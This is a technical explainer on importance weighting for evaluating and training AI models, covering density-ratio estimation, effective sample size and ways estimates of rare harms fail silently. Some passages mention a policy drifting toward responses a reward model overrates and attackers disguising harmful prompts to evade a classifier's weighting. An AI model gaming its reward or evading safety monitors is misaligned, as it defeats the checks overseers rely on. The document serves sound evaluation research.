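# Importance weighting in AI alignment: how it is used and how it fails without warning

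## What an importance weight does and what it assumes

Importance weighting is a statistical method for answering a question about one probability distribution with samples from another. Each sample gets a weight, which is above one if the first distribution would produce that sample more often than the second, and below one if less often. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, use the method mainly because new samples can be hard to get. Human judgements cost money, and a dangerous answer may turn up once in a million tries. So researchers reuse an old model's logs to evaluate a new one, train on comparisons between another model's responses, or refit a safety classifier for new users with labels from earlier users.

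The target distribution is the one we want to learn about, and the source distribution is the one the samples came from. People who evaluate models from logs call the source the logging policy, and people who estimate rare events call it the proposal. A sample's importance weight, or density ratio, is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the source.

### One identity, two estimates

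Write p(y) for the target probability of a response y, q(y) for its source probability, and f(y) for whatever number is of interest, such as a rating of harm. With w(y) = p(y)/q(y), the target average of f is

Σ p(y) f(y) = Σ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y)) · f(y) = Σ q(y) w(y) f(y)

The middle step only multiplies and divides by q(y). The last expression is an average under the source, so we can estimate it using samples from the source.

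Suppose the source is an old model, the target is a new one, and the prompt is a question about how to get past a lock. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume either model can give only four responses.

| Response | Source q | Target p | Weight w | Harm f | q · w · f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| General advice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Partial instructions | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
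| Full instructions | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | 8 | 1.6 |

The old model's average harm is 1.0. The last column adds up to 2.5, which is the new model's average harm, and calculating it required no output from the new model. Full instructions account for 1.6 of that 2.5, although the old model gives them only one time in twenty.

In practice an analyst has n draws from the source instead of the full table. The plain estimate is the average of weight times value over those draws, (1/n) Σ wᵢfᵢ, and it is right on average. The self-normalised estimate, Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Any unknown constant factor in the weights then cancels, so analysts usually choose this estimate when they know the ratio only up to such a factor. It is biased, but according to the textbook *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so in large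 samples it matters much less than the random error.

Neither estimate can recover what the source never produces. Owen (2018) gives the exact conditions in *Monte Carlo*. The plain estimate needs q(y) above zero wherever p(y)f(y) differs from zero. The self-normalised estimate needs q(y) above zero wherever p(y) is, even where f is zero. If the old model never refused, the plain estimate would still settle at 2.5 because refusals do no harm, but the weights would average 0.8 and the self-normalised estimate would settle near 3.1. If the old model never gave full instructions, the plain and self-normalised estimates would settle at 0.9 and about 1.1 respectively, and more draws would not correct them. This problem is called support mismatch, and it occurs when the target puts probability where the source puts none, or so little that the samples never reach it.

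### How much the samples are worth

Unequal weights waste data. The common measure of the waste is the effective sample size (ESS), a rough count of how many equally weighted samples the data are worth:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It equals n when all weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. Dividing by n turns it into the squared mean weight over the mean squared weight. In a large sample the mean weight approaches 1, and the mean squared weight approaches 1 plus the variance of the weights. That variance, taken under the source, is the chi-squared divergence (χ²) of the target from the source. Hence

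ESS/n ≈ 1/(1 + χ²)

In the lock example, the mean squared weight is 1.78 and χ² is 0.78, so a hundred draws from the old model are worth about 56 draws from the new one.

Owen gives a far worse example, in which he estimates the chance that a simulated software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. His first source distribution made every task four times longer on average. Ten thousand draws from it had an ESS of 4.9, and one draw had 43% of the weight. Statisticians call it weight degeneracy when a few samples carry nearly all the total weight.

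The ESS formula doesn't include f, so it can't reflect how the accuracy of the estimate depends on f. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) explains that the original idea was to compare the variance of the weighted estimate with that of an estimate from true target samples, a comparison that does depend on f. The formula is a shortcut that treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the values they multiply. In Owen's project example, he lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, drew 200,000 samples, and got an ESS of about 7,470, under 4% of the draws. Yet the standard error was only about 1% of the estimate, because his source put its draws where the overruns were. ESS can therefore be low when the estimate of a particular quantity is excellent or, as shown later, high when the estimate of another is terrible.

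### Where the method came from

Physicists wrote down the identity while working on radiation shields. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, found it in a report by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, dated 14 June 1949. Gerald Goertzel had a paper on the same idea a week later. Few neutrons cross a thick shield, so the physicists simulated more of the neutrons that might get through and used weights to correct the distortion. They called the method "quota sampling" at first and "importance sampling" from 1950. The statistician W. Edwards Deming remarked that survey experts had known it in various forms for years.

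Horvitz and Thompson (1952) gave the survey version its standard form in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Each sampled unit gets a weight of one over its probability of inclusion, which the course text *Unequal probability sampling* calls the design weight. A household with a one in fifty chance of selection counts as fifty households.

Machine learning adopted the ratio largely through *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). Covariate shift means that some inputs become more or less common while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a classifier that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless faces covariate shift when a product launches among doctors and medical prompts become common, provided that each prompt is as harmful as it was before. The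 probabilities of the label given the input then cancel from the ratio, so the weight depends only on the input. Weighting matters most when the model is too simple to fit the true relation everywhere, because fitting some inputs better then means fitting others worse.

Importance weighting assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, give an extreme case in which the inputs keep their old frequencies but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Every weight would be one, and no amount of unlabelled data could reveal the change. When the samples are a model's responses, the matching assumption is that a response's score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who wrote the response or when. This assumption fails if raters have become stricter since the old logs were collected.

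### Why long responses are hard

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the text so far. The probability of a response y = (y₁, …, y_T) to a prompt x is therefore a product,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

and the weight of the response is a product of token ratios. Small differences compound. If the new model gives each token of some response a probability 2% higher than the old model did, the weight is about 52 at 200 tokens and about 20,000 at 500.

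The waste compounds in the same way. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* shows that, for independent components, the factor 1 + χ² multiplies from one component to the next. Tokens are not independent, but the factors still multiply, approximately, if the divergence at each step is about the same whatever tokens came before. A χ² of only 0.01 per token divides the effective sample size by about 7 over 200 tokens and by about 21,000 over 1,000.

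Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole trajectory as the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the agent's choices and the environment's responses. If the old and new agents face the same environment, the starting-state and response probabilities cancel in the weight. Only the choice probabilities remain, though an agent that acts over many turns may make thousands of choices.

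### The minimum on post-training

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Post-training is everything after that, and much of it relies on people comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score r. A policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

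The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The model cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason to recast preference learning as a game.

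Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn a higher score. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, developers discourage the policy from straying far from a frozen starting model, the reference policy. With p now for the policy and q for the reference, training maximises

(average of r under p) − β · KL(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), is the average under p of the log importance weight, measured in nats. The number β sets the penalty per nat. *The Wasserstein cost of Importance Sampling* (2026) recounts that the number of source samples an estimate needs also depends on the KL divergence, with a cutoff near exp(KL).

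This objective has an exact solution: p(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The importance weight of the ideal policy against the reference is therefore proportional to exp(r(y)/β). In the lock example, with β = 1 and rewards of −0.92, 0, 0.69 and 1.39 for the four responses, training would turn the old model into exactly the new one, with a KL divergence of 0.30 nats from the old model. A reward model with those scores has learned to predict that full instructions will be preferred to general advice four times out of five.

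The compared responses may come from a third policy, separate from both the policy in training and the reference policy. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), for example, distinguishes the policy that wrote the responses from the reference policy. A ratio could compare any two of these three distributions, so it helps to check which two it uses.

### Known, estimated or trained

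An engineer can compute the ratio directly if they have both models, or if they have one and stored the other's probabilities when the response was sampled. The weight is one model's probability for the response divided by the other's. Reinforcement learning on slightly stale samples works this way, and so does evaluation from logs that recorded the probabilities accurately.

Nobody can look up the probability that a user will type a certain prompt, so the analyst must estimate the ratio from samples of prompts from both periods, for instance by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and rates a prompt three times as likely to be new as old, the prompt's weight is three. Zhang and colleagues note that the new prompts need no labels for this, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Kimura and Hino (2024) report in *A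 Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that the estimate becomes much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart, which is when the correction matters most.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the ratio during training. Solving the ideal-policy formula for r gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) plus a constant, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ becomes σ(β log w(y₁) − β log w(y₂)), so one can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a reward model. There is no true ratio outside the training run for the fitted ratio to match. Training fits the log-ratio to the comparisons, which constrain only its difference between the two responses in each pair.

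### Silent failure

A silent failure is an estimate that is badly wrong while the numbers normally used to check it look acceptable. In the lock example, where the true answer is 2.5, twenty draws from the old model are enough to produce one.

| Draws of each response, refusal to full instructions | Plain estimate | Self-normalised estimate | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 3, 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 11.2 |
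| 10, 7, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 14.0 |
| 10, 5, 3, 2 | 4.05 | 3.52 | 10.5 |

The sample in the middle row contains no full instructions, which happens 36% of the time. Its self-normalised estimate is the furthest from the truth of the three, yet its ESS is the highest. Its weights average 0.85 instead of 1, but with twenty draws the average typically differs from 1 by about 0.2, so neither the ESS nor the average weight would reveal the problem.

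The cause here is weight degeneracy that the sample does not yet show. In Owen's project, the sample included a response with a very large weight, and the effective sample size collapsed, as it should. When no such response is drawn, the remaining weights look even. The usual remedies act on the samples already drawn. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with that limit, which lowers variance but adds bias, and it cannot correct for a response that was never drawn. A doubly robust estimate adds a weighted correction to an outcome model's prediction and is consistent if either the weights or the model are right. When a response is missing from the data, the outcome model can help only if it predicts well for that response.

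Support mismatch is a more extreme form of the same problem. Suppose training has raised the chance of some catastrophic response from one in a million to one in a hundred, and left everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, which most people would take to mean that the model has barely changed. There is a 99.9% chance that a thousand samples from the old model won't include the response. If they don't, every weight will be 0.99, the ESS will be a perfect 1,000, and the estimated rate of catastrophe will be zero. Owen gives a milder example, in which an adaptive sampler estimated how often the larger of two random numbers exceeds a high threshold. Either number can exceed it, but the sampler concentrated on one and estimated about half the true probability.

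The last cause is that a person or a training process is optimising the ratio or the quantity it multiplies. Zhang and colleagues imagine a lender whose model has learned that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans. Once the lender acts on this, everyone wears Oxfords and the shoes no longer predict repayment. Similarly, training can shift a policy's probability towards responses that the reward model overrates, and an attacker can word harmful prompts to resemble ordinary traffic so that a classifier gives them a low weight. Optimisation selects for errors in one direction, so they don't average out as ordinary sampling errors do. Collecting more samples from the old source makes the estimate more precise but leaves it wrong.

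## Obtaining the ratios: model probabilities or a trained classifier

When both distributions are language models, an analyst can compute the importance weights from the models' probabilities. For users' prompts, the analyst has to estimate the weights with a trained classifier or a similar method.

### Scoring a response under both models

To score an existing response, an engineer runs the prompt and response through the model and reads off the probability of each token given the text before it. Engineers call this teacher forcing. Since the probability of a long response is tiny, they add logarithms instead of multiplying:

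log w(y) = Σₜ [log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

The first obstacle is often getting access to model probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) reported in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for their chat models. Fireworks AI was the only company they found hosting open-weight models that supported it reliably.

Errors in the individual terms add up. Suppose each difference is 0.01 nats too high, an error of about 1% in the token's probability. Over 500 tokens the errors sum to 5 nats, which makes the weight e⁵ ≈ 148 times too large. Self-normalising would cancel an error common to all responses, but this one grows with length. The weight of a 100-token response is only 2.7 times too large, so the long response counts about 55 times too much relative to the short one. Independent errors that are equally likely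 to be plus or minus 0.01 matter much less, because they typically add up to 0.22 nats over 500 tokens, a factor of about 1.25.

Ordinary sampling settings can produce the one-sided kind of error. Under top-p sampling, the engine keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a total of p, discards the rest, and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With p = 0.99, this raises each remaining token's probability by up to 1%, or 0.01 nats. vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models, by default returns log-probabilities from before this step. An analyst who uses them as the source probabilities understates q at every token, and in the worst case the error reaches the factor of 148.

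Temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, can do more harm. At a temperature of 0.5, two tokens with raw probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have actual chances of 0.94 and 0.06. By default, vLLM's sampling code also applies banned words and repetition penalties after it records the probabilities. The "processed_logprobs" setting returns the final values instead. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises reporting the distribution the token was sampled from. If the target model will run at a temperature of 0.7, p must also be its probability at 0.7. Even with accurate records, there is a support mismatch if the target produces responses containing tokens that top-p discarded, because the source never produces those responses.

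Tokenisation causes a subtler problem. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that converting tokens to text and back may not recover the original tokens, because several token sequences can spell the same text. A model may write "The" as one token or as "T" followed by "he". Suppose the old model wrote the two pieces, with a joint probability of 0.001, and the log stored that probability with the text. If the analyst re-encodes the text as a single token, which has a probability of 0.5 under the new model, the weight gains a spurious factor of 500, even if the two models are identical.

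This is rare in practice. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, decoded and re-encoded responses from four models. The tokens changed in up to 5.2% of responses from the smallest model on school mathematics problems, and in at most 0.39% of responses in every other setting. No more than 0.08% of all tokens changed in any setting. Storing the original token numbers avoids the problem, which may be impossible to correct later. For a simplified model with a separate probability table for each tokenisation, Dong and Qin proved that in general the only reweighting of a training step that makes the two tokenisations agree is one that cancels the step.

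When two models have different vocabularies, their probabilities can be compared for whole texts but not for individual tokens. A text's exact probability is a sum over every token sequence that spells it, which is hard to compute. Earlier work that Dong and Qin cite found that using only the standard sequence usually changes the log-probability by less than half a percent. For a response with a log-probability of −400, that could still be as much as 2 nats, which would change the weight by a factor of about seven.

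Even with the right tokens and settings, two programs can compute different probabilities from the same model because they round differently. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats per token between a standard vLLM engine and the training software. For distributions this close, χ² is about twice the KL divergence, so 1 + χ² compounds to about 2.2 over 500 tokens, enough to halve the effective sample size when the true weights are all one. The real loss may be larger, because some tokens differ far more than the average. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports single tokens whose two probabilities differed by as much as 1.0, the largest difference possible. When Landesberg and Narayan scored a model's responses against an identical copy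 of it, the effective sample size was 26% of the sample instead of nearly 100%.

### Turning a classifier's odds into a ratio

To see how a classifier's output becomes a weight, pool n_p samples from the target with n_q from the source and pick one at random. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a sample x came from the target is

P(target | x) = n_p p(x) / (n_p p(x) + n_q q(x))

The chance that it came from the source has the same denominator, with n_q q(x) on top. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds:

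P(target | x) / P(source | x) = (n_p / n_q) · p(x)/q(x)

If c(x) is a classifier's estimate of P(target | x), the weight is therefore

w(x) = (n_q / n_p) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

If a classifier is trained on 10,000 old prompts and 2,000 new ones, a prompt it rates 50% likely to be new has a weight of five, because the classifier's odds must be multiplied by five to correct for the smaller number of new prompts. Leaving out this factor doesn't affect a self-normalised estimate, where it cancels, but it makes a plain estimate five times too small. It also means that a fixed clipping limit will clip the wrong weights.

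Converting a classifier's probabilities into ratios requires more precise probabilities than classification does. Rating a prompt 99% or 99.9% likely to be new makes no difference to the classifier's accuracy, but it changes the odds from 99 to 999. If the classifier is given only a numerical summary of each prompt, it estimates the ratio for the summary. Weighting by that ratio gives the right average only if, among prompts with the same summary, the quantity of interest has the same average in the old and new traffic.

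### Fitting the ratio directly

Other methods fit a function r(x) to the ratio without using a classifier. Kernel mean matching weights the source samples so that their average values on a very large set of features match the target's. Kimura and Hino warn that matching only a finite number of averages may not recover the true ratio, however much data there is.

KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, chooses r to minimize the KL divergence between p(x) and r(x)q(x). Only one term of that divergence depends on r, so KLIEP maximizes the average of log r over the target samples, subject to r averaging one over the source samples.

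Least-squares fitting minimises the squared error, Σ q(x)(r(x) − w(x))². The true w is unknown, but the only term that involves both r and w is Σ q(x)r(x)w(x), which equals Σ p(x)r(x). Halving the sum and dropping a constant leaves

½ · (average of r² over the source) − (average of r over the target)

and the analyst can compute both averages from samples.

All these methods struggle where the true ratio is huge. The relative ratio avoids huge values by putting a mixture of the two distributions in the denominator:

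p(x) / ((1 − λ)q(x) + λp(x)) = w(x) / (1 − λ + λw(x))

The relative ratio can never exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 1,000 becomes 9.9, and a weight of 4 becomes 3.1. With λ = ½ and equal sample sizes, the relative ratio is twice the classifier's probability, so it stays below two however large the odds are. Using the relative ratio introduces bias, which is worst where the target most exceeds the source. In the lock example, λ = 0.1 would lower the plain estimate of harm from 2.5 to about 2.1, mostly by giving less weight to the full instructions. Kimura and Hino also describe raising the ratio to a power between zero and one, but they consider the relative version more stable to compute, because raising the ratio to a power still requires computing the full ratio first.

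### Why perfect separation is bad news

A classifier learns the ratio from the regions where the two sets of samples overlap. Once it can separate them perfectly, the data barely constrain the size of the ratio. Suppose the true log-odds for a target sample are 20 and the classifier estimates 10. The sample's weight is then too small by a factor of 22,000, but correcting it would reduce the logistic loss on that sample by only 0.00005.

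Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, classifier ratios typically worked when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats and were often badly wrong above it. They isolated the cause in a one-dimensional example with a very narrow bell curve as the target and a broad one as the source. With 10,000 samples the estimate was far off, even though the model had the right form and only one parameter, which rules out a poor model or poor optimisation as the cause. Over the range they tested, exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly. The KL divergence in that example works out at about 13 nats, so 20 is not a safe threshold.

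Small differences across many features can add up to a chasm, even when the samples look alike. Suppose there are 400 independent features, each normally distributed, and the mean of each differs between the samples by 0.3 standard deviations. A classifier that uses one feature identifies the right sample only 56% of the time, but one that uses all 400 does so 99.9% of the time, and the KL divergence is 18 nats. A single trivial feature can also be enough. If a product update adds a fixed phrase to every prompt, the classifier will separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, even if users are asking exactly what they asked before. Removing the phrase before training fixes that case, but some giveaways are harder to find.

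### Telescoping

The remedy that Rhodes and colleagues propose is to split one easy classification into several hard ones. They create intermediate datasets between target and source and use the identity

p/q = (p/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (p_{m−1}/q)

To create intermediate datasets, the method blends numerical samples from one distribution with randomly paired samples from the other, in steadily changing proportions. For discrete data, it swaps one part of a sample at a time. A classifier then estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbouring datasets, which overlap enough for the classifier to make informative mistakes. Multiplying these estimates gives the final ratio.

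In the bell-curve example, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. Rhodes and colleagues then tried correlated bell-curve data with up to 320 dimensions. A single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while telescoping stayed accurate up to 80. On pairs of image grids built from handwritten characters, only telescoping recovered the true value of about 35 nats. Finally, they modeled images of handwritten digits by learning the ratio between the images and artificial noise. Telescoping helped greatly when the noise was simple, but added almost nothing when the noise came from a neural network that already imitated the digits well. One would expect this if single classifiers fail because the two distributions are far apart.

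None of these tests involved prompts. Swapping words between two prompts produces nonsense, and a classifier trained on it would then have to score real text. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge that each classifier's training data differs from the data it is later used to score, though this caused no trouble in their experiments.

Telescoping also doesn't reduce the spread of the true weights. At 20 nats, a weighted average would still need roughly exp(20) samples, or nearly 500 million. Lam, Li and Prusty likewise note in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2020) that weights between distant distributions degenerate even when the exact ratio is known. An accurate ratio at 80 nats is useful for measuring how far apart two distributions are, but not for reweighting one into the other.

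### Flexible networks and the training points

A ratio estimate can also fail when the two distributions are close. In the least-squares objective above, the second term falls as r grows on the target samples, and only the first term, computed on the source samples, penalizes large values. A flexible network can therefore output enormous values at the target points and zero at the source points, which sends the objective towards minus infinity. Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call this train-loss hacking. The logistic loss has a lower bound, but a network can still approach that bound by pushing r towards infinity on the target points. Capping the output doesn't help, because the network then outputs the maximum allowed value at those points.

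Their correction starts from an assumed upper limit R on the true ratio. If C is less than 1/R, then q(x) − Cp(x) is positive everywhere, so the average of r² over the source must exceed C times its average over the target. In a finite sample the fitted r can violate this, and a violation is a sign of the hacking. Kato and Teshima rearrange the objective so that this difference stands alone, and they replace it with zero whenever it is negative:

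max(0, ½ avg_source r² − (C/2) avg_target r²) − avg_target (r − (C/2)r²)

Pushing the difference below zero then has no benefit in training. They also recommend reversing the training step when the difference does fall below zero, although they got similar results without doing so.

They tested this on 1,000 samples from each of two bell-shaped distributions that differ by one standard deviation in a single feature, and added more and more irrelevant features. The numbers are mean squared errors of the estimated ratio.

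| Features | Kernel least squares | Network, uncorrected | Network, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 1.79 | 8.72 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 4.85 | 1.63 |

The true KL divergence is only half a nat in every row, so the distance between the distributions can't explain the uncorrected network's errors. The correction removes most of them. But setting every weight to one would give an error of about 1.72 under the source, which is the variance of the true weights, and with 100 features the corrected network is barely better than that. The table uses 2 for the method's constant, which was at or near the best setting in most rows. With a constant of 20 and 100 features, the error was 11.6, more than twice that of the uncorrected network.

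### Checking the ratios

A trained classifier is first checked for accuracy on samples held out from training. If half the samples come from each distribution, accuracy near 50% means either that the distributions are close or that the classifier has missed the difference. Accuracy near 100% means that the sizes of the weights are largely guesswork. Between these extremes, calibration matters more than accuracy. Of the held-out prompts that the classifier rates 75% likely to be new, about three quarters should be new.

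A second check is to split the source samples at random into two halves, treat one as the target, and run the whole procedure. Every true weight is then one, so any spread in the estimated weights is noise from the procedure. If the ESS on held-out samples is only 60% of the sample count, the weights estimated for the real target will contain at least some of the same noise. When the weights come from model probabilities, the equivalent check is to score a model against an identical copy.

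Finally, the weights should average one over the source, because Σ q(x)w(x) = Σ p(x) = 1. Kato and Teshima tracked this average during training to see whether their networks had gone wrong. Given enough samples, it can also reveal the one-sided error of 0.01 nats per token, which would raise the average weight of 500-token responses to about 148. Analysts should compute the average before self-normalising, which forces it to one. They should use held-out samples if the fitting method constrains the average to one, as KLIEP does. Lam and colleagues note that users of kernel mean matching usually impose this constraint too.

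Weights that are all exactly one would pass this check however much the prompts had changed. A stricter check compares other averages between the new prompts and the weighted old ones. If 30% of the new prompts are about medicine, about 30% of the old ones should be too after weighting. Prompt length, language and anything else that might affect the answer should match in the same way.

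## Checking whether the data can carry the weights

Even with exact weights, the number of samples an analyst needs depends on how far apart the two distributions are and where the quantity of interest lies.

### How many samples the distance requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2015) that roughly exp(KL(p ‖ q)) source samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the log weights of target responses cluster around their average.

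The KL divergence L is the average log weight under the target, so a typical target response has a weight of about e^L. The source produces such a response about e^L times less often than the target does. A sample much smaller than e^L will therefore contain almost none of the responses the target usually gives.

If n = exp(L + t), the average absolute error of the plain estimate is at most

√(Σ p(y) f(y)²) · [e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log w > L + t/2)]

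where P is the probability for a response drawn from the target. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the surplus t grows. The second is small only if few target responses have log weights far above L, which is the clustering condition.

To prove that smaller samples fail, Chatterjee and Diaconis set f to one for every response, so the true answer is one and the estimate is simply the mean weight. If n = exp(L − t), the chance that the mean weight reaches even 1 − δ is at most

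e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ)

Self-normalising doesn't fix a sample that is too small. With such a sample, the self-normalised estimate of the share of target responses with log weights below L − t/2 will almost always be exactly 100%, whatever the true share is.

Suppose the KL divergence between two models is 0.01 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, so importance weighting needs about e¹⁰, or 22,000, samples. This is closer to a minimum than to a comfortable number. When the models differ slightly at every token, the variance of the log weight is about twice the KL divergence. The log weight therefore has a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats, and roughly half of the target model's responses have weights above 22,000.

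*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for estimating the probability of an event. Nearly every target draw inside the event must have a weight far below n times the event's probability, where n is the number of samples. If the event is "any response at all", its probability is one, so nearly every target response must have a weight far below n. In the 1,000-token example, n must be about 35 million just to exceed the weights of 95% of target responses.

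### Why a typical run comes out too low

The plain estimate is right on average, but most runs are too low and rare ones are far too high. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the source is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which requires about 3,700 samples.

A source draw with 50 heads has a weight of 0.00016, while one with 70 heads has a weight of about 3,700. The target gives 70 or more heads 55% of the time, but a sample of a thousand source draws has a 96% chance of including no such result. The mean weight in those samples averages about 0.45 instead of one. In the other 4% of samples it averages nearly 15, which brings the overall average back to one.

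Chatterjee and Diaconis ran this example with up to a million draws. The standard deviation estimated from the sample stayed fairly small throughout, even when the actual error was large. The variance formula is also an average over the source, and the same rare draws dominate it, so a sample without them gives too low an estimate of the error.

They also proved a general result about stopping once the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance. For each tolerance, there is a single sample size by which sampling will probably have stopped for any pair of distributions, however far apart they are. Their bound on that size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is an objection in principle, not a practical one like the coin example.

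### When KL and chi-squared disagree

The chi-squared divergence gives a second way to estimate how many samples are enough. When f is one everywhere, the mean squared error of the plain estimate is exactly χ²/n, so n must be well above χ² for the error to be small. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) uses the inequality KL ≤ log(1 + χ²), which means the chi-squared requirement is never much below exp(KL), though it can be far above.

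| | exp(KL) | 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 coins, 50% against 70% heads | 3,700 | 2.8 million |
| 1,000 tokens, 0.01 nats each | 22,000 | about 400 million |

1 + χ² is the ordinary average of the weights of target responses, which a few enormous weights can dominate. exp(KL) is their geometric average, which such weights affect much less. In the coin example, the mean squared error counts the 4% of runs that come out far too high. χ² gives the number of samples needed to keep the error from those runs small, while KL gives only the number at which a typical run starts to be about right.

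Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore think the variance-based number is larger than necessary. Sanz-Alonso considers chi-squared the sharper requirement whenever the weights have finite variance, and recommends KL when they don't. They differ partly because they want to estimate different things. Sanz-Alonso proves that some estimate will go wrong when there are too few samples by the chi-squared measure, but that estimate may be the average of the weight itself, which is an extreme choice of f. For a harm rating between 0 and 10, KL is the better guide to whether a typical run can work. An analyst who wants to publish a standard error still needs the variance to be under control.

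The two measures sometimes agree. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) studied rare events in systems with a little random noise. As the noise shrank, the sample sizes based on KL and on the variance grew at the same rate and differed only by constants.

### A region the sample misses

KL can also make the data look far more adequate than they are. Suppose an old coding model puts a security hole in one program in 100,000, and a new model does so in one program in ten. The models are otherwise identical. The harm f is 1 for an insecure program and 0 for a secure one, so the true average harm under the new model is 0.1. An insecure program has a weight of 0.1/0.00001 = 10,000, and a secure program has a weight of about 0.9.

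The KL divergence is

0.1 · log(10,000) + 0.9 · log(0.9) ≈ 0.83 nats

and exp(0.83) is between two and three samples. But the clustering condition fails badly. The log weight is 9.2 for a tenth of the target's programs and −0.1 for the rest, so the average of 0.83 describes neither group. The error bound remains true but is useless. For 1,000 samples it allows an average error of 0.27, and the quantity to be estimated is 0.1.

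Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for the probability of an event. It replaces KL(p ‖ q) with KL(p_A ‖ q), where p_A is the target restricted to the event A and rescaled to add up to one. For insecure programs this is log(1/0.00001) = 11.5 nats, so about 100,000 samples are needed. Chi-squared gives about 1,000, which is also far too few for this purpose. An error that is small compared with one can be very large compared with 0.1.

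Even 100,000 samples are too few for a reliable estimate. Beh and colleagues point out that the estimate is zero whenever none of the n samples is an insecure program, which happens with probability (1 − q(A))ⁿ, where q(A) is the old model's probability of writing one. For 100,000 samples, that probability is 37%. An estimate within about 10% of the truth requires roughly a hundred insecure programs, which takes about ten million samples from the old model.

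With 1,000 samples, almost every run looks like the middle column of this table.

| | No insecure program | One insecure program |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of such a run | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Plain estimate (truth: 0.1) | 0 | 10 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 0 | 0.92 |
| ESS | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Largest weight as a share of the total | 0.1% | 92% |
| Mean weight | 0.90 | 10.9 |
| 95% interval, normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −10 to 30 |

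As in the lock example, the ESS is highest when the sample has missed the harm. An analyst who discards runs because their ESS is low will lose the only runs that reveal the security hole.

### Effective sample size and the largest weight

The ESS formula uses only the weights in the sample, so it can't account for any that the sample missed. It also leaves out f. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) notes that the same weighted sample can be fine for estimating one quantity and disastrous for another. For example, the plain estimate of the harm rate from the 1,000 old programs is only as accurate as one from about 0.09 of a new program. The same programs would still be good enough for a rough estimate of average program length, if insecure programs are about as long as others.

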